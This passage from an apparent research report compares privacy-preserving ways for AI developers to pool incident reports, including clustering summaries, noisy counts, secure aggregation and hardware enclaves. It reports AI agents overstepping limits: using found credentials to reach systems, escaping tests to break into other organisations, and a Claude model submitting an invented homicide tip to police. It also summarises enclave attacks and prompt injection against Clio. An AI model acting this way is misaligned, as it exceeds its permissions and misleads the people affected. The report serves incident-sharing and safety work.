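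| Clio's cluster description | AI agents used passwords and keys they had come across to reach systems outside their permissions. |
| Urania's keywords | agent, credentials, permissions, software, network |
| Urania's description | AI agents and access control in software development |

Clio's cluster description would be a useful warning, since other developers could search their logs for stray passwords. But it omits the build server, the gap they would most need to check for. It also omits the deleted record, unless many other agents in the cluster had deleted records too.

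Urania's keywords don't show what the agent did, because the same five words would also fit a report about an agent that found a password and refused to use it.

Both outputs also require many similar reports. The five developers in the earlier example had 13 incidents in a year. With a minimum cluster size of 25, as in CanaryBench, Clio would publish nothing about them. Lowering the minimum to three would allow some descriptions, but each could cover three incidents at a single company unless Clio also required several accounts.

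Urania would have too little data to overcome the noise it adds. If four of the 13 reports formed a cluster, no keyword could have a true count above four. With 200 words on the list, the noise alone would typically raise at least one unrelated word to a count of about five at the weakest privacy setting in the table, and about 25 at the strongest. The cluster's description could therefore be about something that never happened.

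### The operator still holds the text

Clio and Urania each have a single operator that holds all the conversations, so neither removes the need for a trusted data steward. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers never saw the raw conversations, but the conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, where a small number of authorised staff can read them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania doesn't address the risks of collecting data centrally. A steward for AI incidents could use either system to publish findings more safely and reduce how much its staff read, but developers would still have to send it their reports.

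Anthropic found that badly worded questions can produce misleading categories, which are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. It removed one question's results from the Oxford study for this reason. It also warns that if a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a problem even where there was none. Someone analysing incident reports would probably ask that kind of question.

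Another weakness of Urania is that it protects a single conversation but not everything a user has written. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) addresses this with DP-SPIN, a system that scores each text against a fixed list of concepts and caps each user's total contribution. DP-SPIN then adds noise to the totals, and a language model writes a report from the noisy totals. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints, among other texts, and mentions incident reports as a possible use. But DP-SPIN still needs a trusted operator and, like SCRAM's questionnaire, has no category for a new kind of failure.

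*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need a trusted operator. Each user's device converts a text into an embedding, and two servers help find groups of similar texts without seeing any individual text or embedding. The system averages the embeddings in each common group, adds noise and generates artificial texts from the results. This works only if the servers don't collude and everyone follows the protocol. The system is also designed to avoid generating anything close to a rare text, so it would leave out the first report of a new kind of AI failure.

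## Reading private text inside sealed hardware

Clio and Urania can summarise text that few people read, but one company still holds all of it. A secure enclave can prevent that company from reading the text, because a program inside the enclave works on decrypted text while the machine's operator sees only encrypted data. Google uses enclaves to study what people record on their phones. In a small pilot, Anthropic and a British government institute tested one for evaluating AI models.

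### How the hardware keeps the operator out

Cloud companies run their customers' programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical server. The software that manages them, called the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how a feature of AMD's server chips stops the hypervisor from reading it.

A small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each protected virtual machine and never reveals it. Data are readable inside the chip, but the chip encrypts them before sending them to the memory modules, so a hypervisor that inspects the memory finds only ciphertext. The hypervisor could still try to swap one encrypted page for another or put back an old one, so the chip keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and raises an error if a page is out of place.

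Attestation shows outsiders which program is running. When a virtual machine starts, the separate processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of everything loaded into the machine. It signs the measurement with a key derived from fuses set when AMD made the chip. A remote user checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one. If someone has changed even one line of the program, the measurements will differ.

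A measurement is a long number, so users also need a way to link it to readable source code. Google publishes source code that anyone can rebuild into exactly the same program, and records the program's hash in a public log that nobody can alter without being detected. Phones upload data only if the log has the right entry, so Google can't show auditors one program and run another on some users' data.

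### One voice note from phone to chart

Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how Google applies this to Recorder, a voice-recording app on its Pixel phones. The developers wanted to know what people use it for, such as reminders or business meetings. Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the example of a voice note in which someone reminds themselves to call an insurance office about a client's claim, and reads out a policy number, a phone number and an address. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain the steps such a note would go through:

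1. If the user has agreed to share data for improving the app, the phone may select the transcript.
2. The phone gets a public key from a key service, which itself runs in an enclave. It checks the service's attestation and the public log.
3. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use.
4. A processing program starts in another enclave and proves its identity to the key service. If it matches the policy, the service gives it the decryption key.
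5. Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, reads the transcript inside the enclave and labels it "reminder". The program then resets the model before the next transcript.
6. The program counts the labels, adds noise and drops the rare ones.
7. The key service records that this upload has been used, and only then unlocks the result for the analysts.

Here is an invented example of the last steps:

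| Label | Transcripts | With noise | What analysts see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 4,120 | 4,121 | 4,121 |
| Business meeting | 2,305 | 2,303 | 2,303 |
| Alien encounter | 1 | 2 | Nothing |

Google used ε = 1 for the Recorder results. It has to drop rare labels because noise alone can't hide a label that only one transcript could have produced. A small number, δ, added to the right-hand side of the usual DP formula allows for a very small chance of such a leak.

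Suppose the designers set δ to one in a million. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, a label with a single transcript exceeds a threshold *T* with probability

½ × e^(−(T − 1))

This is one in a million when *T* is about 14. The threshold hardly matters when a batch contains around 100,000 transcripts, as Google's can. But the five developers have only 13 incidents, and even if all 13 had the same label, the program would probably withhold it.

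Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee user-level, whereas Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions agree only if each phone uploads once in the period the result covers. If a phone sent ten uploads, its user's total ε could be as high as 10.

The analysts got a chart of how common each topic was. Lagzdin and Ramage don't mention any resulting change to Recorder. They also describe a use closer to incident analysis, in which a second model in the enclave grades Recorder's summaries. Developers could learn how often the summaries fail on real recordings.

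Google had already tested the approach on Gboard, its phone keyboard. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that in two days it found 3,600 Indonesian words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. Previously, each phone had added its own noise, which took weeks and gave a weaker privacy guarantee, with an ε of 10 per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. In the new system, a program that outsiders can inspect runs inside an enclave and adds noise once to the combined counts, which reduced ε to about 1.1 per week.

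### Why analysts can ask anything

Recorder's analysts can change the prompt at any time, because the access policy fixes ε, δ, the counting program and how many times that program may use an upload, but not the prompt. An analyst could try to single someone out with a prompt such as "Answer yes if the transcript mentions this policy number, and otherwise no."

The guarantee still holds because it covers every possible way of labelling transcripts. If two sets of transcripts differ in one transcript, their lists of labels differ in at most one label, whatever the prompt, and the noise is large enough to hide one label. If the prompt made the model copy the whole transcript as its label, that label would have a count of one and the program would withhold it.

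This argument requires the model to read each transcript separately. If the model could remember earlier transcripts, one voice note could change thousands of later labels, so the program resets the model each time. The argument also requires the limit on reusing uploads, because without it an analyst could repeat a question until the noise averaged out. The key service keeps the record of past uses together with the decryption keys, so an operator who wiped the record would also lose the data.

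The amount of noise can also leak information. The software sets it based on how many groups a typical upload contributes to, which it estimates using the 83rd percentile. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who mixes one person's upload with 82 fake ones that contribute to a single group and 17 that contribute to two. The 83rd value is then the number of groups that person's upload contributes to. To prevent this, Google adds noise to the estimate too.

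### Secure aggregation inside the enclave

In May 2026, Google announced a design that protects data with encryption as well as hardware. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new ways to get data out of enclaves. They therefore run secure aggregation inside the enclave, so that even the program there never handles an individual phone's unencrypted number. Someone who broke into the enclave would find only ciphertext, which they would still have to decrypt.

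Google's older aggregation protocols needed phones to stay online. In a common design of this type, each pair of phones agrees on a random mask, which one phone adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three phones have the numbers 3, 0 and 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The first and second phones agree on a mask of 20, the first and third on 50, and the second and third on 35.

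| Phone | Calculation | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 + 20 + 50 | 73 |
| Second | 0 − 20 + 35 | 15 |
| Third | 7 − 50 − 35 | 22 |

The three messages add up to 110, which leaves 10, the correct total. But if the third phone loses its connection before sending, the masks of 50 and 35 don't cancel, and the other two phones have to help remove them. A phone also can't agree on masks until it knows who else is taking part. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) points out that if ten phones become available per second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may have dropped out by then.

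In their protocol, each phone sends one message and can then disconnect. It picks a random key, adds it to its number, and sends the result with an encrypted copy of the key. If the three phones pick the keys 41, 88 and 60, they send 44, 88 and 67, which add up to 99 after dropping the hundreds. The server also adds up the encrypted keys, using homomorphic encryption. A committee then helps it decrypt only the total of the keys, which is 89 after dropping the hundreds. The server subtracts 89 from 99 to get 10, the total of the phones' numbers. The real protocol uses larger numbers and lattice-based encryption, and Google's version also adds noise to the total.

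The committee can consist of other phones, and more than half of its members must be honest. As with SCRAM, a dishonest server might pass off one entry as the total, so Willow has a version in which a committee also checks what the server added up. In Google's design, attestation shows which aggregation program the server is running.

The extra protection works for sums, but a language model can't read a transcript that stays encrypted, so the phone would have to label it. Cheu and colleagues note that models small enough for a phone do this less well. Google's first planned use is SafetyCore, an Android service that looks for unwanted content on the phone. The phone would send only data about how well the service works, not the content.

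AI developers' computers are much more powerful than phones, so developers could label their incident reports on their own machines and submit only numbers, which would give them both layers of protection. But each developer would then have to trust the others to run the agreed model on their real reports.

### A joint evaluation with stand-in secrets

An AI developer may not want to hand over its model to an evaluator, and the evaluator may not want to reveal its test questions to the developer. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an attempt in late 2024 to protect both with an enclave. The team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

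GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so no real secrets were involved. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection.

Each organisation also made a fake version of its secret in the same format. A researcher used these to write the evaluation code, which both organisations then reviewed and approved. The enclave received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the test and sent the result to the researcher. It then shut down, and any remaining data were deleted.

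Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. Participants spent most of the rest reaching agreement, even though they were already on the same call. They found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real evaluation.

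The 28 minutes don't include setting up the servers or changing firewall rules. Approval would probably take longer if a mistake could expose a valuable model. Trask and colleagues consider the speed of the computation an ordinary engineering problem, and name the approval process as the main subject for future research. Five AI developers would have five sets of reviewers, each with a reason to object to different questions.

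### Who still has to be honest

Enclaves reduce the number of people who can read the data, but they leave several others whom participants must trust:

- **The chip maker** could build in a back door or lose control of its keys. Cheu and colleagues assume that it doesn't collude with the operator. Asad and colleagues note that researchers have already extracted a secret from AMD's first chips of this type that let them forge attestation.
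- **Code reviewers** have to notice mistakes and back doors. Attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe, and a program with a back door gets a perfectly valid signature. Publishing the code helps only if competent people read it.
- **Whoever approves the questions** has more or less power depending on the output. Nobody outside Google has to approve Recorder's prompts, because the noise protects individuals whatever the question. It doesn't protect a whole industry from an embarrassing total, so AI developers might still want a veto.
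- **The server's owner** can't read the encrypted memory directly, but can see the size of each upload and how long the program runs. An unusually long incident report could be recognisable from its size.

Users also need to reach the right machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages, among others.

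### What attackers have extracted from enclaves

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks on the main kinds of server enclave. Some require the attacker to place a small device between the processor and its memory. These include Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, and the later TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs only a brief visit to the server. Other attacks need no inserted device. XCA's *Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes one, and The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers another.

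| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access and a device costing under €50 | Extracted sensitive data from protected servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Extracted secret signing keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Control of the server's software, a brief visit and a device costing under $200 | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel chips |
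| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered a disk-encryption key from an AMD test machine |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up software, plus a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory and forged attestation on an AMD chip |

These were laboratory demonstrations, and The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. But forged attestation is especially serious because a user could send a secret report to a malicious program that appears to be the approved one.

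The chip makers responded differently to the two types of attack. After TEE.fail, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD produced fixes for Mior and Skyfall, but customers get them through server makers, and AMD scheduled the last server updates for December 2026.

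A lasting defence against the physical attacks would require changes to how chips encrypt memory. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for this unrealistic and proposes checking who looks after the machine instead. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that standard attestation gives no evidence that a machine is in a guarded building. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each chip it manages, and users check the certificate along with the attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a similar system that Intel has drafted for its own chips.

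Such a certificate brings back a trusted organisation, although this one guards a building instead of reading reports. For AI incidents, that organisation shouldn't be an AI developer or a cloud company that competes with one. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders among the ways an attacker could get physical access. A subpoena therefore remains a risk, but a court would have to order someone to break into the hardware instead of handing over a file. Google's key service erases its keys after a set time, which would make older uploads unreadable, but outsiders can't verify that it does so on schedule.

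### Could an enclave release a whole paragraph?

An enclave can release anything the approved program produces. The developers could let a model read all their incident reports inside an enclave and publish a paragraph about a new kind of failure. That would be far more useful than a count, but the design would lack the protection that makes Recorder's prompts safe. An analyst could ask the model to quote a report, or a developer could plant instructions in its own report, as in the attack on Clio.

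The code would also be much harder to review. For Recorder, reviewers need to check the program that counts labels and adds noise, and it doesn't matter if the model behaves badly. If the model's own words left the enclave, reviewers would have to predict what it would write about reports they had never seen, and they would have to approve every prompt.

Someone could instead check each paragraph before its release. A second model could do this inside the enclave without showing the text to anyone, but Clio's privacy check caught none of the leaks in the CLIOPATRA tests.

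The developer that submitted the report would be a better judge of what is secret. The enclave could encrypt the draft so that only that developer could read it, and publish it if the developer agreed. Nobody else would learn anything before publication, but the developer could remove embarrassing details that others need. If the draft combined reports from several developers, each would see details from its rivals' reports before anyone had approved them.

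An independent reader could check a combined draft without seeing the original reports. They could remove a name or a password, but they might not realise that an unusual sequence of events pointed to one company. To judge that reliably, they would need to know what was in the reports, and would then be doing part of a data steward's job.

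## An AI incident report put through each method

AI developers have begun to share some information about failures, but their current schemes rely on people who read reports.

### How developers share now

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange information about flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or planning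 for incidents.

The Forum says the first year brought concrete safety improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. It thinks near misses are better shared voluntarily than reported formally to a government, and warns that companies will hold back if joining a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report. American companies have had such a duty since October 2026, when the White House began requiring AI companies to report security incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Companies must also fix the problems, but the announcement specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Cryptography could hide a developer's incidents from its rivals, but it wouldn't remove this duty.

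In August 2026, the Linux Foundation published a draft for comment of a broader scheme that would create the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. They could withhold parts of that report for security, legal or investigative reasons.

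SAFE would take reports in confidence, look for patterns across them and publish advice, so it would be a data steward. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor will control it. The alliance behind the draft includes more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, among them Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members when the draft came out.

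### Reporting forms that don't match

Before developers can add up their incidents under encryption, they have to describe them in the same codes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Five of them show how much the forms differ:

| Form | What it accepts | How it classifies a report | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
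| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | By flaw and attacker's tactic | 5 | 9–20 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | By flaw | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Safety incidents | By harm | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | By impact | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a security database | All incidents | By impact and harm | 15 | 53 |

No simple rule converts one form's codes into another's, because the codes can describe a flaw, a tactic or a harm. If an AI agent sends somebody false information, one form might classify the incident as misinformation and another as the agent having too much freedom to act.

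Many useful facts have no code. To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know the model's version, the mode it was running in and how the user reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

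Most of these forms are for outsiders reporting a flaw in a company's product. A developer's internal records are probably fuller, but there is no reason to expect two developers' records to match.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI as a common form. The reporter first answers three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The reporter then classifies the flaw using standard lists and can fill in up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report that the reporter can keep or send to several organisations at once.

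Such a report would be much easier to use in a secure computation than an email. But anyone who adopts FLARE-AI can replace its lists with their own. If two developers did this, they could no longer add up their results. Longpre and colleagues expect that some recipients will still need to contact the reporter for details that no single form can collect.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A real incident shows what coding keeps and loses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic was running on the live web on 18 July 2026. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". It reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a Philadelphia police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near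 the street named on the page, although the website had no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic's instructions prohibited five kinds of action: logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. They didn't prohibit submitting forms in general.

The tip ended up marked as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Police say they heard about it on 7 October, but Anthropic says 8 October. The company described the case the next day in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

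Neither of the current schemes clearly covers this event. Dangerous capabilities, which includes model autonomy, is the closest of the Forum's three categories, but filling in a web form hardly qualifies. SAFE is for security incidents, and the model didn't break into anything. If SAFE did apply and its deadline ran from discovery, a member in Anthropic's position would have had to tell the exchange by 2 October, five days before the police learned of the event.

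Here is how a developer might code the tip in five fields:

| Field | Entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Developer's own test | The model made up its own tasks on random pages |
| Internet access | Live | Whether the access was deliberate, as the task suggests, or a mistake |
| Type of action | Submitted a form on a real website | The form contained a false account of seeing a suspect |
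| Severity | No known harm | A false tip could have misled a murder investigation |
| Time to detection | 31 to 90 days | It took 72 days, and the police heard at least nine days later |

Other people might reasonably code the incident differently. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, while the police called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police stressed that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Someone going by the tip's wording could code the action as deception, but someone who accepted Anthropic's explanation would not.

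The five fields also don't record what the instructions left out, which is probably the most useful fact for other developers. A sixth field could record the cause as "incomplete instructions", but that wouldn't tell developers what to add to their own instructions.

### What another developer would get

No known trial has tested these methods on incident reports from competing AI developers, so the comparison below is inferred from how the methods work elsewhere. It assumes the same five developers as before, and the outputs are invented.

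| Method | What another developer would get |
|---|---|
| Secure sum | "Forms submitted on real websites: 4" |
| Noisy count | "Forms submitted on real websites: about 3" |
| Private set intersection | Nothing, unless it had recorded the same website or supplier |
| Sealed report | Nothing, until it filed a report with the same codes |
| Model-written summary | "AI agents doing practice tasks submitted invented information to live websites", if there were enough similar reports |
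| Secure enclave | "Your test instructions don't rule out submitting forms" |

### A secure sum

A developer that saw the total of four could search its own logs for submitted forms and tell its test agents not to submit any. But it wouldn't know whether the four forms were police tips or newsletter sign-ups. It also wouldn't know whether the agents had ignored an instruction or never received one, and these two problems need different remedies.

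The developers would also have to agree on what to count. Aydogan reports that Anthropic told the US State Department about another case, in which one of its models submitted 19 visa applications in August 2026 and one in May. With the false tip, that makes 21 forms on two government websites, or three episodes if the August applications count as one. If each developer chose its own rule, the total would mean very little, and nobody could detect the problem from the encrypted entries.

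Separate totals for the five fields wouldn't show which codes belonged to the same incident. The group could count combinations instead. If the fields had 4, 3, 10, 4 and 5 possible entries, there would be

4 × 3 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 2,400 combinations

The five developers had 13 incidents in a year, so almost all the combinations would have a count of zero, and most of the others a count of one. The secure sum would in effect publish every coded record without its owner's name.

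This could be useful because no steward would have to receive the records and remove the names. Anyone could see that a developer's own test on the live web had led to a form being submitted, and that nobody had noticed for at least a month. However, a rare combination of details might still suggest whose incident it was, and the cause would be missing.

### Noisy counts

Adding noise to the total would make it harder to tell whether the false tip had happened, but it would also make the total less useful as a warning. At ε = 1, a single incident could make an alarm at most about 2.7 times as likely as it would be without that incident.

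For example, the group could decide to investigate whenever the noisy count of submitted forms exceeded 2.3. With Laplace noise, this would happen 5% of the time when there had been no incidents. The chance of an alarm would rise with the true count:

| True number of incidents | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 91% |

The group would probably miss the first incident and notice the fourth. In the earlier five-developer calculation, hiding a developer's whole record would take about ten times as much noise, so even the fourth incident would hardly change the result.

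False alarms may be tolerable if investigating one only means searching stored logs. If the group lowered the alarm level to 0.7, it would catch a single incident 63% of the time and get a false alarm 25% of the time. With ten types of action, though, it would expect two or three false alarms in every period without incidents. Five developers would have to investigate each one, and they might soon start ignoring the alarms.

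### Private set intersection

Private set intersection (PSI) needs an exact item to match, and the obvious one here is the address of the police website. The model reached that site by chance, so another developer's agent is unlikely to have had trouble there too.

Supplier names might work better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

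If a second developer had used the same partner and noticed unexplained internet traffic, both could have entered the partner's name and found a match. PSI would have revealed only the name, but that would have been enough for them to talk to each other and check the partner's other tests.

A developer could abuse this by entering every supplier it could think of to find out which ones had been involved in its rivals' incidents. This would probably be easy, because so few companies build such tests. The supplier would also have no say, although it could lose customers over a match even if the developer had caused the misconfiguration.

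The group could also match the coded records themselves. But if one developer recorded "no known harm" and another recorded "minor harm" for similar incidents, their records wouldn't match. Matching on fewer fields would produce more matches, but more of them would pair incidents with little in common.

### A sealed report

A sealed report, as in Callisto's 2018 design, would preserve the full account of the incident. Anthropic could have encrypted its description of the false tip, including the instructions, under a key derived from some of the codes. If another developer had later filed a report with the same codes, both reports would have become readable. The second developer could then have compared the two sets of instructions and corrected its own.

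A developer that hadn't yet had such an incident would have the most to gain but would get nothing. Two similar incidents at one company wouldn't help either, because the system would have to ignore repeat reports from the same source. This would apply to the visa application in May and the false tip in July, which both came from Anthropic's models.

Whether two reports match also depends on how broad the codes are. Bot Mutiny reports that in May 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Google's model Gemini guessed login details and got into the websites of three real companies. That case wouldn't match the false tip under a narrow code such as "submitted a form", but it would under a broad one such as "acted on a real website without permission". Even if the reports matched, the two developers might have little to teach each other, since Google was testing hacking skills and Anthropic had set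 its model ordinary web tasks.

The codes would also be easy to guess. If the key depended on the setting, internet access and type of action, the field sizes above would allow only 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 keys. A rival could file invented reports under the most likely combinations and open any real reports that matched. An outside lawyer could check each match first, as Callisto's counsellors do, but would then have to read both reports.

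### A model-written summary

The details a summary preserves depend on the question given to the model. A summary of what the AI did would mention the form. If the question was what should have prevented the incident, the summary might include that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but not forms. Another developer could use that information immediately.

However, a system like Clio would probably keep the useful detail only if enough other reports described similar gaps, which is unlikely with 13 reports a year.

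Anthropic's report shows how much a short description can leave out, even when people write it. One of its four categories is "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". A developer that read only this line might tell its agents to avoid sensitive forms. It wouldn't learn that Anthropic had already prohibited five kinds of action and missed this one, which suggests that listing forbidden actions is a weak safeguard. A developer that knew about the incomplete list might block all submissions unless someone had approved them.

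A more detailed summary would also carry more risk, since any mention of a police form would make the case much easier to recognise.

### A secure enclave

With an enclave, the group wouldn't have to publish anything. Each developer could submit its incident reports along with the instructions it gives its test agents. A model inside the enclave would compare each developer's instructions with the failures described in the reports, then encrypt its advice to that developer so that no one else could read it.

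A developer whose instructions had the same gap as Anthropic's would learn that they allowed agents to submit forms, and could correct them before anything went wrong. The other methods could also lead it to search its logs or change its instructions, but with this one it would learn which instruction was missing. The developer could guess that somebody had had trouble with forms, but wouldn't know who or where.

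A dishonest developer could learn more by submitting invented instructions with many gaps and seeing which gaps produced warnings. Each warning would suggest a kind of failure that another developer had had. The group could limit submissions to one per quarter, but a single set of instructions could still contain dozens of gaps. With only five developers in the group, even a vague warning might confirm a rumour.

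The developers would also have to approve the program and trust the hardware and the people with access to it. They could not easily check the model's work. If the model overlooked a gap, the developer would get no warning and might wrongly conclude that its own instructions were safe. An engineer who read the reports might notice a broader problem that nobody had asked the model about.

### Is it a solvable engineering problem?

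The insurance proposal *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats pooling incident data as a solvable engineering problem, while the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted see incident sharing as a priority that still needs work.

Both can be right, partly because insurers and developers need different things. An insurer mainly wants to know how often AI agents fail and how much the failures cost. It could collect these figures from the many companies that use agents, and the methods work well on numbers from a large group. A developer wants to know what to change in its systems, and it has few competitors to learn from.

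### Few developers

With only six companies in the Forum's pilot, each can have a large influence on any total, but counts can still show a trend. The five developers had about three incidents per quarter. They would notice a rise to 12 even with noise that protected each incident at ε = 1. A rise to five would be hard to distinguish from the noise, because the noise in the difference between two quarters has a standard deviation of 2.

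But the number of known incidents also depends on how hard developers look. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. Counting incidents by date of discovery would have shown a sudden rise in the summer, even though at least one was months old.

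Dividing by the number of runs doesn't solve this, because the same company can have very different rates depending on which runs it counts. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million.

A secure sum could add up the runs as well as the incidents, but only if the developers agreed on which runs to include and supplied the figures. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

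### Rare and new failures

Developers can't count a kind of failure that has no code, and noise hides a kind that has happened only once. But they can add a code after each new kind of incident. After the false tip, for example, they could add "submitted a form" and search their old logs for earlier cases.

Searching a developer's records is more practical than it used to be, because AI models can do much of it. Anthropic first scanned its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it had flagged. A new code could therefore be sent to developers as a search to run on their own records, as the US drug regulator sends queries to insurers. The search might still miss incidents. An earlier one by Anthropic missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

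OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had got out of their tests, and Anthropic didn't need every detail of the attack to decide to do so. A coded record such as "cybersecurity test, reached the open internet" might have had the same effect. With only one incident to count, a noisy count probably wouldn't have prompted the check.

Somebody still has to recognise the new kind of failure and propose the code. At a single company, staff who read the first report can do this. If they keep the report private, other developers won't know that they need a new code. The company could propose one without explaining why, but its rivals might guess that it had recently experienced such an incident.

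### No shared categories

The differences between reporting forms are easier to fix, because agreeing on a list of codes requires no new cryptography. FLARE-AI is a reasonable starting point. Its designers received feedback from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Developers would also need to apply the codes consistently. They could practise on public incidents without revealing any secrets. Each developer could code the false tip, the visa applications and Google's login case separately, then compare its answers with the others'. If they disagreed about the tip's severity, they could clarify the definition before coding confidential incidents.

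That would make totals more reliable, but it would have to be repeated as the codes changed. If a code for submitted forms were added in October, that month's totals could be hard to compare with earlier ones unless every developer also recoded its old incidents.

### Details that identify the author

Removing names may not hide who wrote a report, because other people often know about the incident. In its October report, Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release the same day, and a State Department official disclosed the figures on visa applications.

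Anthropic had already put its own name on the report, so this did it little extra harm. The effect could be much worse in an anonymous pool. If the group published a record of a false tip to a police website and the police then named the company that had contacted them, readers would know whose record it was. Encryption can't prevent this, because the police aren't a party to the protocol.

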